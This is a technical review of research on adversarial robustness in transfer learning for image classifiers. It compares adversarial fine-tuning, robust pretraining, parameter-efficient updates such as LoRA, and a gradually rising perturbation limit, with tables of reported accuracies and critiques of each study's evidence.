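Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet model adversarially as a baseline for their own defence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 1.34% to 74.53%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.54% to 80.68%. On Alphabet, accuracy under attack rose from 2.90% to 99.79%. Adversarial fine-tuning removed most of the weakness to this small attack, at least on these two datasets. But they didn't repeat any of the inheritance tests on these models or train any model adversarially from scratch.

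Two later papers are more relevant because their attacks use the pretrained model directly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, built universal perturbations on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 and used them against models adapted to classify traffic signs. When only the last layer was adversarially trained, the perturbations still succeeded more than half the time on average. Adversarially training the whole network improved robustness somewhat but noticeably lowered clean accuracy.

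*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, DTA, that perturbs each image separately. It pushes the pretrained transformer's internal representation of the perturbed image away from that of the original, without access to the fine-tuned model. With perturbations limited to 10/255, DTA caused an average error rate of 93.11% in models given ordinary full fine-tuning, across three kinds of pretraining and ten datasets.

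They then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by at most 4/255, using either DTA or PAP, an earlier attack that builds one pattern for all images. The table gives accuracy under DTA at 10/255. The column for ordinary fine-tuning is 100% minus the reported error rate.

| Pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on PAP images | Fine-tuning on DTA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.06% | 26.25% | 87.75% |
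| Contrastive | 25.18% | 24.35% | 88.13% |
| Filling in hidden patches | 10.08% | 96.25% | 94.52% |

Training on DTA images almost eliminated the effect of DTA, even when the perturbations exceeded twice the limit used in training. Training on PAP images gave little protection against DTA in two of the three models, although the same models kept about 98% accuracy under PAP. A network can evidently learn to ignore one family of perturbations computed from its baseline weights and stay sensitive to another. In standard adversarial training, the perturbations target the model's current weaknesses, which should make such narrow protection less likely. Zheng and colleagues did not test this or train a model from scratch.

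*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights further from their starting point than ordinary fine-tuning does. This is weaker evidence about whether brittle features carry over, because the extra movement could remove brittle features, damage useful ones, or both.

### The warm-start penalty

Baseline weights can also do lasting harm unrelated to attacks. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of their CIFAR-10 training data until it converged, then continued on all of it. Its accuracy on held-out images was 51.7%, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from random weights, though both fitted the training images equally well. Both figures are low because the experiment used a small fixed learning rate and no data augmentation.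 Even a few epochs on the first half lowered the final held-out accuracy.

Adding adversarial training to both phases did not close the gap. Depending on the strength of the adversarial training, clean accuracy was 50.4% to 52.7% for the warm-started networks and 54.8% to 55.6% for the randomly initialised ones. These results don't show whether a warm start also lowers robust accuracy.

Some combinations of learning rate and batch size let warm-started networks match those trained from scratch. But the warm-started networks then took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. If removing inherited non-robust features required as much forgetting, fine-tuning would save much less time.

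Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which shrinks every weight θ and adds a little random noise p before training continues:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

When new data arrived in batches, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch at each stage and took much less time. They also pretrained on one dataset and trained on another. Ordinary warm starts often helped when target data were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful, while the shrunken weights did at least as well as the better of warm starting and training from scratch. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, where ImageNet weights added almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. Whether shrinking the weights would also weaken inherited non-robust features is an open question.

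### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to compare how well adversarial fine-tuning and adversarial training from scratch protect against perturbations built from the pretrained weights. Such a study would need two ImageNet models with the same architecture and clean training but different random initial weights. It would adversarially fine-tune both on one target dataset and adversarially train a third network on that dataset from random weights, using the same attack and early stopping for all three.

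The perturbations would come from model A as it was before fine-tuning. Let D be the drop in accuracy that they cause in each final model. Then

$$D_A - D_B \quad\text{and}\quad D_B - D_{\text{scratch}}$$

separate what the network inherited from A's particular weights from what any ImageNet start would bring. This supplies the control missing from Zhang and colleagues' test.

The perturbations should be somewhat larger than the training limit, because a model that withstands every perturbation within the limit will also withstand A's, regardless of which features it inherited. The three models should also have similar robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Otherwise, a difference in general robustness could be mistaken for inheritance. Measuring D after 5, 10 and 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning would show whether a short run is enough.

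Even if both differences were near zero, the brittle features might still be present but suppressed. A few epochs of clean training on all three models could reveal this. If the weakness to A's perturbations returns sooner in the model that started from A, then adversarial fine-tuning suppressed the inherited features without removing them.

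## When the starting model is already robust

Clean pretraining may leave brittle features that fine-tuning doesn't fully remove. A developer could avoid this by pretraining adversarially, so that fine-tuning only has to carry existing robustness over to a new task. A robust starting model is nearly essential when fine-tuning updates only a few of the weights. When it updates all of them, the benefit ranges from nothing to more than ten points of robust accuracy, and only part of that variation has a clear explanation.

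### Adversarial pretraining on small ImageNet images

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on them. They then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR for five epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate they used when training from scratch. They measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

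| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then five epochs on all layers | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then last layer only | – | 46.6% | – | 26.1% |

Shortly before, Kaiming He and colleagues had argued that ImageNet pretraining speeds up later training but doesn't improve final accuracy. That holds for clean accuracy here, but robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points.

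The CIFAR-10 gain depends on a weak baseline, however, because the from-scratch figures come from Mądry and colleagues' overfitted model. Rice and colleagues stopped training early and reached 57.7% with the same architecture and no ImageNet images. On CIFAR-100, early stopping gave 28.1%, so about five points of the gain there may be real, although the networks may differ. Marius Mosbach tested the pretrained CIFAR-10 model with a stronger attack, running PGD for 100 steps from 1,000 random starting points, and accuracy fell to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

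The five-epoch count also excludes the adversarial pretraining. Four epochs of that pretraining, even at the reduced resolution, take about as much compute as 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR.

The two routes also differ in data, because the fine-tuned network was trained on over a million extra adversarially perturbed images. The gain could therefore come from those images and not from the order of training. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from a smaller network's pretraining data, robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. The gain evidently didn't come from extra pictures of the same kinds of object, but it could still come from extra natural images in general.

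They also report, though without figures, that pretraining with no attack, or with an attack that aims for one particular wrong class, gave no substantial robustness. This may mean that the images help only if the network sees them under a suitable attack. However, Jeddi and colleagues later reached 51.7% in ten epochs from clean CIFAR-10 weights, so a clean start can support at least moderate robustness under a different short schedule.

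### The same images in both phases

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used the CIFAR-10 training images for both pretraining and fine-tuning, which removed the difference in data. They tried three *self-supervised* pretraining tasks, which need no human labels: choosing the right patch to fill a gap, telling how far an image has been rotated, and working out the order of shuffled pieces. Each pretrained model supplied the first three blocks of a ResNet-50, and the remaining layers started from random weights. The ranges below cover the three tasks, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD.

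| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | Epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all layers | 47.22% | 99 |
| Clean | Adversarial, all layers | 50.42–50.95% | 45–60 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all layers | 49.61–51.05% | 46–50 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, pretrained blocks frozen | 32.59–45.10% | 47–64 |
| Adversarial | Clean, pretrained blocks frozen | 2.68–18.22% | 82–99 |
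| Adversarial | Clean, all layers | 0.00% | 86–93 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning supplies most of the final robustness, while robust pretraining mostly makes fine-tuning faster. Their results support the first claim, since clean fine-tuning of all layers removed all the robustness from pretraining. This is consistent with the feature purification prediction that clean training restores the dense mixtures.

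Clean pretraining shortened fine-tuning about as much as robust pretraining did. On average over the three tasks, fine-tuning took 50 epochs from a clean start and 48 from a robust one, and the models that started clean ended up 0.4 points more robust. Replacing the attack with random noise during pretraining also led to nearly the same result, 50.2% to 51.3%.

Even the gain of about three points over training from scratch may be partly due to how Chen and colleagues selected their models. They chose each model by its clean accuracy, which for the run from scratch meant epoch 99, long after the learning-rate cuts at epochs 30 and 50. Robust overfitting had probably set in by then. The gain also may not require a separate pretraining phase. They compared their rotation model with an earlier method that trains on rotation and adversarial classification together in a single run. The jointly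 trained model was 0.74 points more robust against PGD, but it had lower clean accuracy and did worse against twelve kinds of attack that neither model had trained on.

### What a last layer can inherit

In both studies, robust features kept some of their robustness when later training left them unchanged. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, give a condition under which this has to happen. Let g(x) be the vector of features that a frozen network computes from an image, and let the new last layer give class j the score f_j(x) = W_j · g(x). If y is the predicted class, its lead over another class j under attack is at least

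$$f_y(x) - f_j(x) - \|W_y - W_j\|_2\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The prediction can't change if this is positive for every other class, so the classifier is robust at x whenever

$$\max_{\delta}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 < \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2} .$$

The left side is how far an attack can move the features, which only the pretrained network determines. Training the last layer changes only the right side, by separating the classes more widely relative to the size of the weights. When an attack can move the features far, as it can after clean pretraining, a last layer can rarely separate the classes widely enough.

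The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an attack may move the features a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the label. In Nern and colleagues' experiments, every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but so did many that didn't meet the condition. A related bound on the average loss was loose by a factor of about 9 to 55 in their classification tests.

The sensitivity of the features also depends on the images, so robust pretraining doesn't guarantee robust features on every new task. Nern and colleagues took a network adversarially pretrained on ImageNet and trained new last layers on clean images. Under attack, the features shifted by an average of 2.75 on Intel Image (landscape and street photographs), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The attack raised the loss by 0.14, 4.14 and 9.4 respectively. They think the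 likely cause is the large difference between ImageNet and the low-resolution images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

### Updating a small share of the weights

Between the last layer and the whole network are methods that keep the pretrained weights almost entirely fixed, which saves storage when one model serves many tasks. The best known is *LoRA*, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

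$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx .$$

Here r is the shared inner dimension of A and B, and α is a scaling constant. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) set r to 16 and added such products in two places per attention layer. For ViT-B, this gives about 0.6 million trainable weights in a network of 86 million.

Hua and colleagues compared six methods of adversarial fine-tuning with a perturbation size of 8/255, starting each from both standard and robust ImageNet-pretrained weights. Adapters are small extra modules, and visual prompts are trainable vectors joined to the input of each attention layer. The table shows robust accuracy for ViT-B under 10-step PGD.

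| What fine-tuning changes | CIFAR-10, standard start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech256, standard start | Caltech256, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 50.45% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 36.68% |
| LoRA | 47.68% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 45.16% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 46.51% |
| Visual prompts | 31.40% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 46.79% |
| Bias terms | 31.19% | 52.94% | 16.07% | 47.19% |
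| Last layer only | 0.21% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 48.22% |

Updating a few weights usually gave better robustness than updating all of them when the starting model was robust, but always gave worse robustness when it was a standard model. Hua and colleagues explain the worse results by arguing that updating so few weights can't add enough robustness to a model that has none. Small updates can recombine the pretrained features but can do little to change how each one responds to a perturbation.

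The number of weights changed can't be the whole explanation, since LoRA came within three points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 while changing less than 1% of them. Wang and colleagues likewise matched full fine-tuning of ViT-B by training a well-chosen 5% of its weights, while a random 5% did badly. Some of the low scores on Caltech256 also reflect a failure to learn the task at all. From the standard starting model, LoRA reached only 1.01% accuracy on clean images, so its 1.07% under attack is little evidence of brittle features.

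Pretraining on a larger clean dataset did not make up for the lack of a robust starting model. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B from CLIP, it reached a robust accuracy of 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256, lower than when they started from ordinary ImageNet weights.

To estimate how much robustness the models inherited, they also fine-tuned the robust models on clean images. On Caltech256, a Swin-B transformer kept 47.10% robust accuracy when only the last layer was trained, but 0.16% when all weights were. With adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 54.47% for the last layer and 49.13% for all weights. They infer that the model inherits most of its robustness in last-layer training but gains nearly all of it during full fine-tuning. The inference about full fine-tuning doesn't follow, because clean training can destroy robustness that adversarial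 training would have kept. Starting from a standard model, full adversarial fine-tuning of the same Swin-B reached only 34.77%, so about 14 points depended on the robust start.

The robustness a model keeps when only its last layer is trained also depends on the perturbation limit used in pretraining, which was 4/255 for these models. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 dog breeds, training only the last layer of Swin-B gave 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 68.5% for adapters. At 8/255, adapters did better, with 36.3% compared with 30.9%.

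### A robust last layer before full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning should be able to do at least as well as last-layer training, since it can change the same weights and more. Yet on Caltech256 it did worse. The likely reason is that a new task needs a new last layer, which normally starts from random weights W. With p as the predicted probabilities and e_y as the vector that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient that reaches the features is

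$$\nabla_g L = W^\top(p-e_y).$$

While W is random, the direction of this gradient is also random, so the first updates can damage robust features before the last layer has learned to use them.

The remedy that Hua and colleagues propose, *robust linear initialisation*, has two steps:

1. Freeze the robust pretrained network and adversarially train the new last layer.
2. Keep that layer as the starting point, then adversarially fine-tune the whole network or one of the smaller sets of weights.

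For Swin-B with full fine-tuning, the robust last layer gave these results, again under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Random last layer | Robust last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.12% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.62% | 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 49.13% | 55.42% |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 31.55% | 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.79% | 45.57% |

Average robustness rose by 6.2 points, and clean accuracy by 7.7. Stanford Dogs accounts for two thirds of the robustness gain, and without it the average gain is 2.6 points. Its pictures come from ImageNet, which makes it an unusually easy case for ImageNet features. Full fine-tuning also added almost nothing on this dataset, since the final model had the same clean and AutoAttack accuracy as a model with only its last layer trained.

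The method helped less when fine-tuning updated few weights. Averaged over the five datasets, it added 0.5 to 2.2 points for bias terms, adapters and LoRA, but it made all three less robust on CUB200. It also requires two rounds of adversarial training. A version that needs less compute trains the last layer on clean images in the first round. With full fine-tuning, this version's robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower than the adversarial version's on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points lower on Caltech256.

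Hua and colleagues suggest a way to predict, with little compute, whether training only the last layer will be enough. If last-layer training matches full fine-tuning on clean images, it tends to match or beat it on adversarial images too. Across 51 models, the relative gaps in clean and robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.90. However, the calculation reuses each model in many pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests.

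### Forty pretrained models under three budgets

The most extensive evidence against a general preference for robust starts comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. Its 40 pretrained models include five with adversarial pretraining, all on the ordinary ImageNet, also called ImageNet-1k. The target datasets are small, with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images each. Every model went through fine-tuning with standard adversarial training and with *TRADES*, a loss that has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

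$$L(f(x),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

Its first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second measures how much the predicted probabilities change on the attacked image x′. In training, β was 1 and the limit was 4/255.

The researchers tested each model on clean images, on ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and against AutoAttack under three norms. The percentages below, calculated from the published totals, are averages over these five tests and the six datasets, so they are not robust accuracies in the usual sense.

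| Fine-tuning | Best robust start | Best other start |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 50 epochs | ConvNeXt-B, 55.4% | ConvNeXt-B, clean ImageNet-22k, 66.0% |
| All weights, 5 epochs | ConvNeXt-T, 25.8% | Swin-B, clean ImageNet-22k then 1k, 24.2% |
| Last layer, 50 epochs | DeiT-S, 30.4% | EVA02-B, trained to fill in hidden patches, 27.0% |

The study's main ranking uses a *Borda score* rather than these averages. Each model gets points for its place on each test and dataset, and the points are added up. Models that were already robust at the start took the first three places with five epochs of full fine-tuning, and again with last-layer training. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth.

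The winning ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-22k. With the same architecture and loss, training from clean ImageNet-1k weights reached 54.7%, slightly below the 55.4% reached from robust weights. The winner's large lead therefore seems to come from the larger pretraining dataset rather than from clean pretraining itself. But more data did not help every network. For ViT-B with TRADES, the average was 41.7% from clean ImageNet-1k weights and 30.7% from ImageNet-22k weights.

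Five architectures appear with both a clean and a robust ImageNet-1k start. With two losses each, they provide ten comparisons in which the pretraining dataset is the same:

| Fine-tuning | Robust start has the higher average | Robust start has the higher Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 50 epochs | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All weights, 5 epochs | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Last layer, 50 epochs | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

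For long full fine-tuning, neither start is better overall. Robust starts did better for DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with both losses, while clean starts did better for ViT-B and ConvNeXt-T. On the tighter budgets, robust starts have a clear advantage in the rankings but not in average accuracy. A model can get a high Borda score by doing slightly better than most on many tests, even if its accuracy is low on all of them.

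Accuracy was low after five epochs. But the batch size was 1,042, so five epochs amounted to only about 5 to 35 weight updates, depending on the dataset. Most of the models had hardly begun to learn the new task, so these results are a poor test of what a short but adequate run can do.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring fine-tuning in epochs. The number of training images processed, including repeats, is a fairer measure of its length. The last column shows the difference in robust accuracy between starting from a robust model and starting from a clean one when fine-tuning updates all weights.

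| Study | Target data | Images processed | Gain from a robust start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.0–2.7 million | −1.3 to +0.6 points |
| Hua and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | about 1 million | +1.2 (ViT-B), +7.3 (Swin-B) |
| Hua and colleagues | Caltech256 | about 590,000 | +10.8 (ViT-B), +14.4 (Swin-B) |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, 50 epochs | Six small datasets | 51,000–346,000 | Mixed (average over five tests) |

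Hendrycks and colleagues trained for five epochs, which covered 250,000 images. On four of the six small datasets, 50 epochs covered fewer images than that, so the Hendrycks group's "short" run and the benchmark's "long" one were of similar length.

The number of weights that training can change better explains when the starting model needs to be robust. If training updates only a few weights, most of the robustness usually has to come from the starting model, but adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights can build much of it even when the model was pretrained without adversarial training.

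A robust starting model still helped in full fine-tuning for Hua and colleagues but not for Chen and colleagues, probably because their pretraining data differed. Chen and colleagues ran adversarial pretraining on the same images they used for fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues added more than a million ImageNet images, and their gain was larger on Caltech256, which has only 57 training images per class. Adversarial pretraining may therefore help mainly because it exposes the network to attacks on more images than the target task provides.

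Model size may matter too. In the benchmark, moving from medium to large networks improved scores by 12% with robust pretraining and 43% with ordinary supervised pretraining. The robust medium-sized models already scored well, so they had less room to improve.

None of this explains the conflicting results on ViT-B. Hua and colleagues found the robust start better on both datasets, while in the benchmark the clean start led by 10.7 points with TRADES and 11.9 with standard adversarial training. Both studies updated all the weights and compared ImageNet-1k starts. But they used different robust models, and the benchmark's average gives clean images and corruptions as much weight as each attack. The benchmark also limited hyperparameter search to 140 minutes per configuration, so large networks got fewer trials than small ones. Running both pairs of ViT-B weights through the same fine-tuning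 and the same AutoAttack test would show whether the models or the methods are responsible. The benchmark includes no model adversarially pretrained on ImageNet-22k, so it can't show whether a robust start would keep its advantage with as much pretraining data as the best clean start.

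## Why adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary models can fail on new tasks

Starting from a robust model often helps, but almost all downloadable pretrained models were trained without adversarial perturbations. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adversarially fine-tuned six such models on five datasets. In many runs, the models hardly learned the new task, even on clean images. They did learn it when training began without perturbations and gradually raised the limit on perturbation size. Both approaches started from the same weights, so much of the failure must come from how fine-tuning introduces the robust objective.

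### Low accuracy on clean images

Four of the models (ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50) had ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet. The other two were a ViT and a ConvNeXt from CLIP. Caltech256 covers many kinds of object, while the other four datasets require finer distinctions between 200 bird species (CUB), 120 dog breeds, 196 car models or 100 aircraft variants. Each run updated all the weights for 50 epochs, and the standard method used the full perturbation limit from the first epoch.

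After adversarial fine-tuning with a perturbation limit of 4/255, ViT-B had 6.40% clean accuracy on Aircraft, and the CLIP ConvNeXt had 2.80% on Cars. Ngnawé and colleagues call this *suboptimal transfer*, meaning clean accuracy far below what ordinary fine-tuning of the same model achieves. Even weak attacks can cause it. When the researchers fine-tuned ViT-B and Swin-B at limits from 1/255 to 9/255, the smallest limit lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%.

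The damage depended more on the task than on the model. Averaged over the six models, clean accuracy at 4/255 was 65.42% on Caltech256 but 6.37% on Aircraft. The same method worked well on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, where Swin-B reached 97.15% clean and 85.07% robust accuracy. But familiar images are not enough for good results, since Swin-B reached only 61.89% clean accuracy on Stanford Dogs, whose pictures also come from ImageNet.

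### A late start on the new task

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on clean validation images rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation limit of 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. For Swin-B on Cars, the clean loss was almost as high as the adversarial loss during the first 20 epochs. The model had not yet learned to recognise the cars, even in unaltered images.

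Ngnawé and colleagues define the delay as the number of epochs before validation accuracy passes 5%. They report a correlation above 90% between the delay and the severity of suboptimal transfer, and suggest that a late start leaves too little time to learn the task. The learning rate makes this worse. It follows a cosine schedule and falls to roughly a third of its peak by epoch 30, so a model that only starts learning at that point gets both fewer and smaller updates.

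The correlation is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. Some runs never passed 5% accuracy in 50 epochs, so by definition they had both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. Stronger perturbations could also cause both the delay and the low accuracy, without one causing the other. Longer runs at the fixed limit would help show whether lack of time is the problem, but all the experiments stop at 50 epochs.

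### Raising the limit gradually

The remedy, *Epsilon-Scheduling*, changes the perturbation limit during training. If ε_g is the target limit and t is the epoch, then

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[4pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37 based on Swin-B on Aircraft, one of the worst failures. In that case, ordinary fine-tuning had nearly reached its final accuracy by epoch 11, and the average delay at a fixed limit was about 37 epochs.

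With a target of 4/255, the model therefore trains on clean images until epoch 12. The limit is 1.28/255 at epoch 20, 2.88/255 at epoch 30, and the full 4/255 from epoch 37 onwards. By the K + 1 rule with seven attack steps, the scheduled run needs 316 passes per training image instead of 400, if the code skips the attack while the limit is zero.

The table gives results at a perturbation size of 4/255 for a few of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Robust accuracy is accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack with automatic step sizes. The next part of this section defines expected robustness.

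| Model and dataset | Limit in training | Clean | Robust | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, Aircraft | Fixed | 6.40% | 2.80% | 4.48% |
| | Scheduled | 58.60% | 13.20% | 34.95% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | Fixed | 2.80% | 1.60% | 2.23% |
| | Scheduled | 90.90% | 74.10% | 84.33% |
| Swin-B, Dogs | Fixed | 61.89% | 26.89% | 44.17% |
| | Scheduled | 72.70% | 24.32% | 48.50% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | Fixed | 67.47% | 40.02% | 53.74% |
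| | Scheduled | 76.55% | 34.74% | 55.67% |

Clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations, but robust accuracy at the full limit fell in nine. All nine involved models with supervised pretraining, on Dogs, Caltech256 or CUB, where the fixed limit had worked at least moderately well. The schedule therefore prevents failures, but in some of the other runs it raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. At a target of 8/255, where the fixed limit failed more often, robust accuracy fell in only three combinations, one of them by 0.03 points.

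The gains held in the few cases where Ngnawé and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack. For Swin-B on Aircraft and Cars, the scheduled models' robust accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under the weaker attack. Even with scheduling, robustness can still be modest. ViT-B on Aircraft loses more than three quarters of its correct answers under attack.

### What expected robustness measures

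*Expected robustness* is the average accuracy over all perturbation limits from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon .$$

In practice, Ngnawé and colleagues measure accuracy at steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. If A_i is the accuracy at a limit of i/255, the value for a target of 4/255 is

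$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{A_0}{2}+A_1+A_2+A_3+\frac{A_4}{2}\right).$$

The measure is higher for a model whose accuracy declines slowly as the attack gets stronger, a difference that can't be seen from the two endpoints alone. It suits a setting where every perturbation size up to the target is equally likely. At each size, the perturbation is still the most damaging one the attack can find.

Expected robustness can hide a weakness at the full limit, which an attacker who can choose the perturbation size would normally use. Suppose one model's accuracy at the five limits is 90%, 70%, 45%, 20% and 0%, while another's is 50%, 48%, 45%, 42% and 40%. Both have an expected robustness of 45%, although the first has no robustness at the target. ResNet-50 on Caltech256 is a milder real example. Its expected robustness rose by 1.9 points while its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by 5.3. Expected robustness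 improved in all 30 combinations at both targets, but that doesn't mean the schedule always produces a model that better withstands the attack it was trained for.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys useful features

Adversarial fine-tuning can fail when the robust objective is applied at full strength from the start, even though a model with good features should adapt quickly if fine-tuning refines what is already there. Ngnawé and colleagues think that large perturbations distort features the new task needs before the model has learned to use them. To avoid this, their schedule lets the model adapt first and then changes the objective in small steps.

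Their experiments with other schedules support the importance of small steps. These results are for Swin-B on Cars at a target of 4/255.

| Clean training until epoch (T₁) | Full limit from epoch (T₂) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20% | 31.90% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30% | 40.30% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.20% | 29.50% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90% | 1.40% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70% | 43.20% |
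| 25 | 50 | 84.30% | 24.80% |

When the limit jumped from zero to its full value at epoch 12, validation accuracy dropped to its initial level and never recovered, which was far worse than using the full limit from the beginning. Raising the limit gradually without any clean epochs gave 82.30% clean accuracy, so the slow increase evidently matters more than the clean phase. The increase also shouldn't be too slow, because runs that reached the full limit only at the end were less robust than those that reached it by epoch 25 or 30.

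The order of the perturbations matters too. Ngnawé and colleagues tried drawing a random perturbation limit between zero and the target for each epoch. These limits average half the target, as do those in their schedule if the epochs are numbered 0 to 49. For the CLIP ConvNeXt on Aircraft, clean accuracy was 7.10% with random limits and 81.70% with the schedule.

The new last layer may cause some of the failures. Based on Hua and colleagues' argument, its random initial weights may send misleading gradients into the pretrained features. That can't explain the collapse at epoch 12, because the last layer had already learned the task by then. Large updates may have contributed to that collapse, since the learning rate starts low and was probably much higher by epoch 12. Jeddi and colleagues used a learning-rate schedule with a slow start to prevent this kind of forgetting.

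None of this directly measures what happened to the features. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) saw similar instability early in the adversarial fine-tuning of a CLIP image encoder and also suspected a loss of pretrained knowledge, but their evidence is again a fall in clean accuracy. A network that scores near chance could have lost its useful features or stopped using them. One could tell which by freezing the failed network and training a new last layer on clean images. If that layer did much worse than one trained on the original network, the features would be gone.

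*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports results from fine-tuning a robustly pretrained Swin-B on Caltech256, using PGD with a very high perturbation limit of 24/255. Updating all the weights gave 2.94% clean accuracy, whereas training only the last layer gave 80.41%. The pretrained features were therefore good enough for the task, and full fine-tuning could in principle have kept them, so the fault was in the training. Because this model started out robust, the result also shows that robust pretraining doesn't rule out such failures if the perturbations are strong enough.

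### Tuning and the missing run from scratch

The fixed-limit runs may also have failed partly because of their settings. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by clean accuracy, in a 30-minute search for each configuration, and reused the fixed-limit settings for the schedule. The comparison was fair to the fixed limit in that the schedule got no tuning of its own. But a full run took 15 minutes to an hour, so each search can't have included many complete runs.

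*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which shares several authors with this work, ran a 140-minute search that tuned separate learning rates for the pretrained layers and the new last layer, judging them by the robust loss. With the same CLIP ConvNeXt weights, a fixed limit of 4/255 and 50 epochs of standard adversarial training, accuracy averaged 51.4% over five tests and six datasets, including Aircraft and Cars. If the model had failed on both of those, it would have needed an average of about 76% on the other four to reach 51.4%. It probably didn't fail on both, which suggests that careful tuning can prevent some of the failures without a schedule.

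Ngnawé and colleagues trained no model from random weights, so their results can't show whether starting from an ordinary pretrained model is better or worse than starting from scratch. The 6.40% clean accuracy on Aircraft is far below that of ordinary fine-tuning, but a randomly initialised ViT-B might do no better on the dataset's 3,334 training images. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, a transformer trained adversarially from scratch on CIFAR-10, a much larger dataset, reached only about 26% accuracy on its training images after 40 epochs.

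A fair comparison would also need to try raising the limit gradually for the network trained from scratch. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues had already found that raising the limit linearly helps vision transformers trained from scratch, while Tianyu Pang and colleagues found little benefit for residual networks. Models trained from scratch can therefore also be sensitive to an abrupt robust objective.

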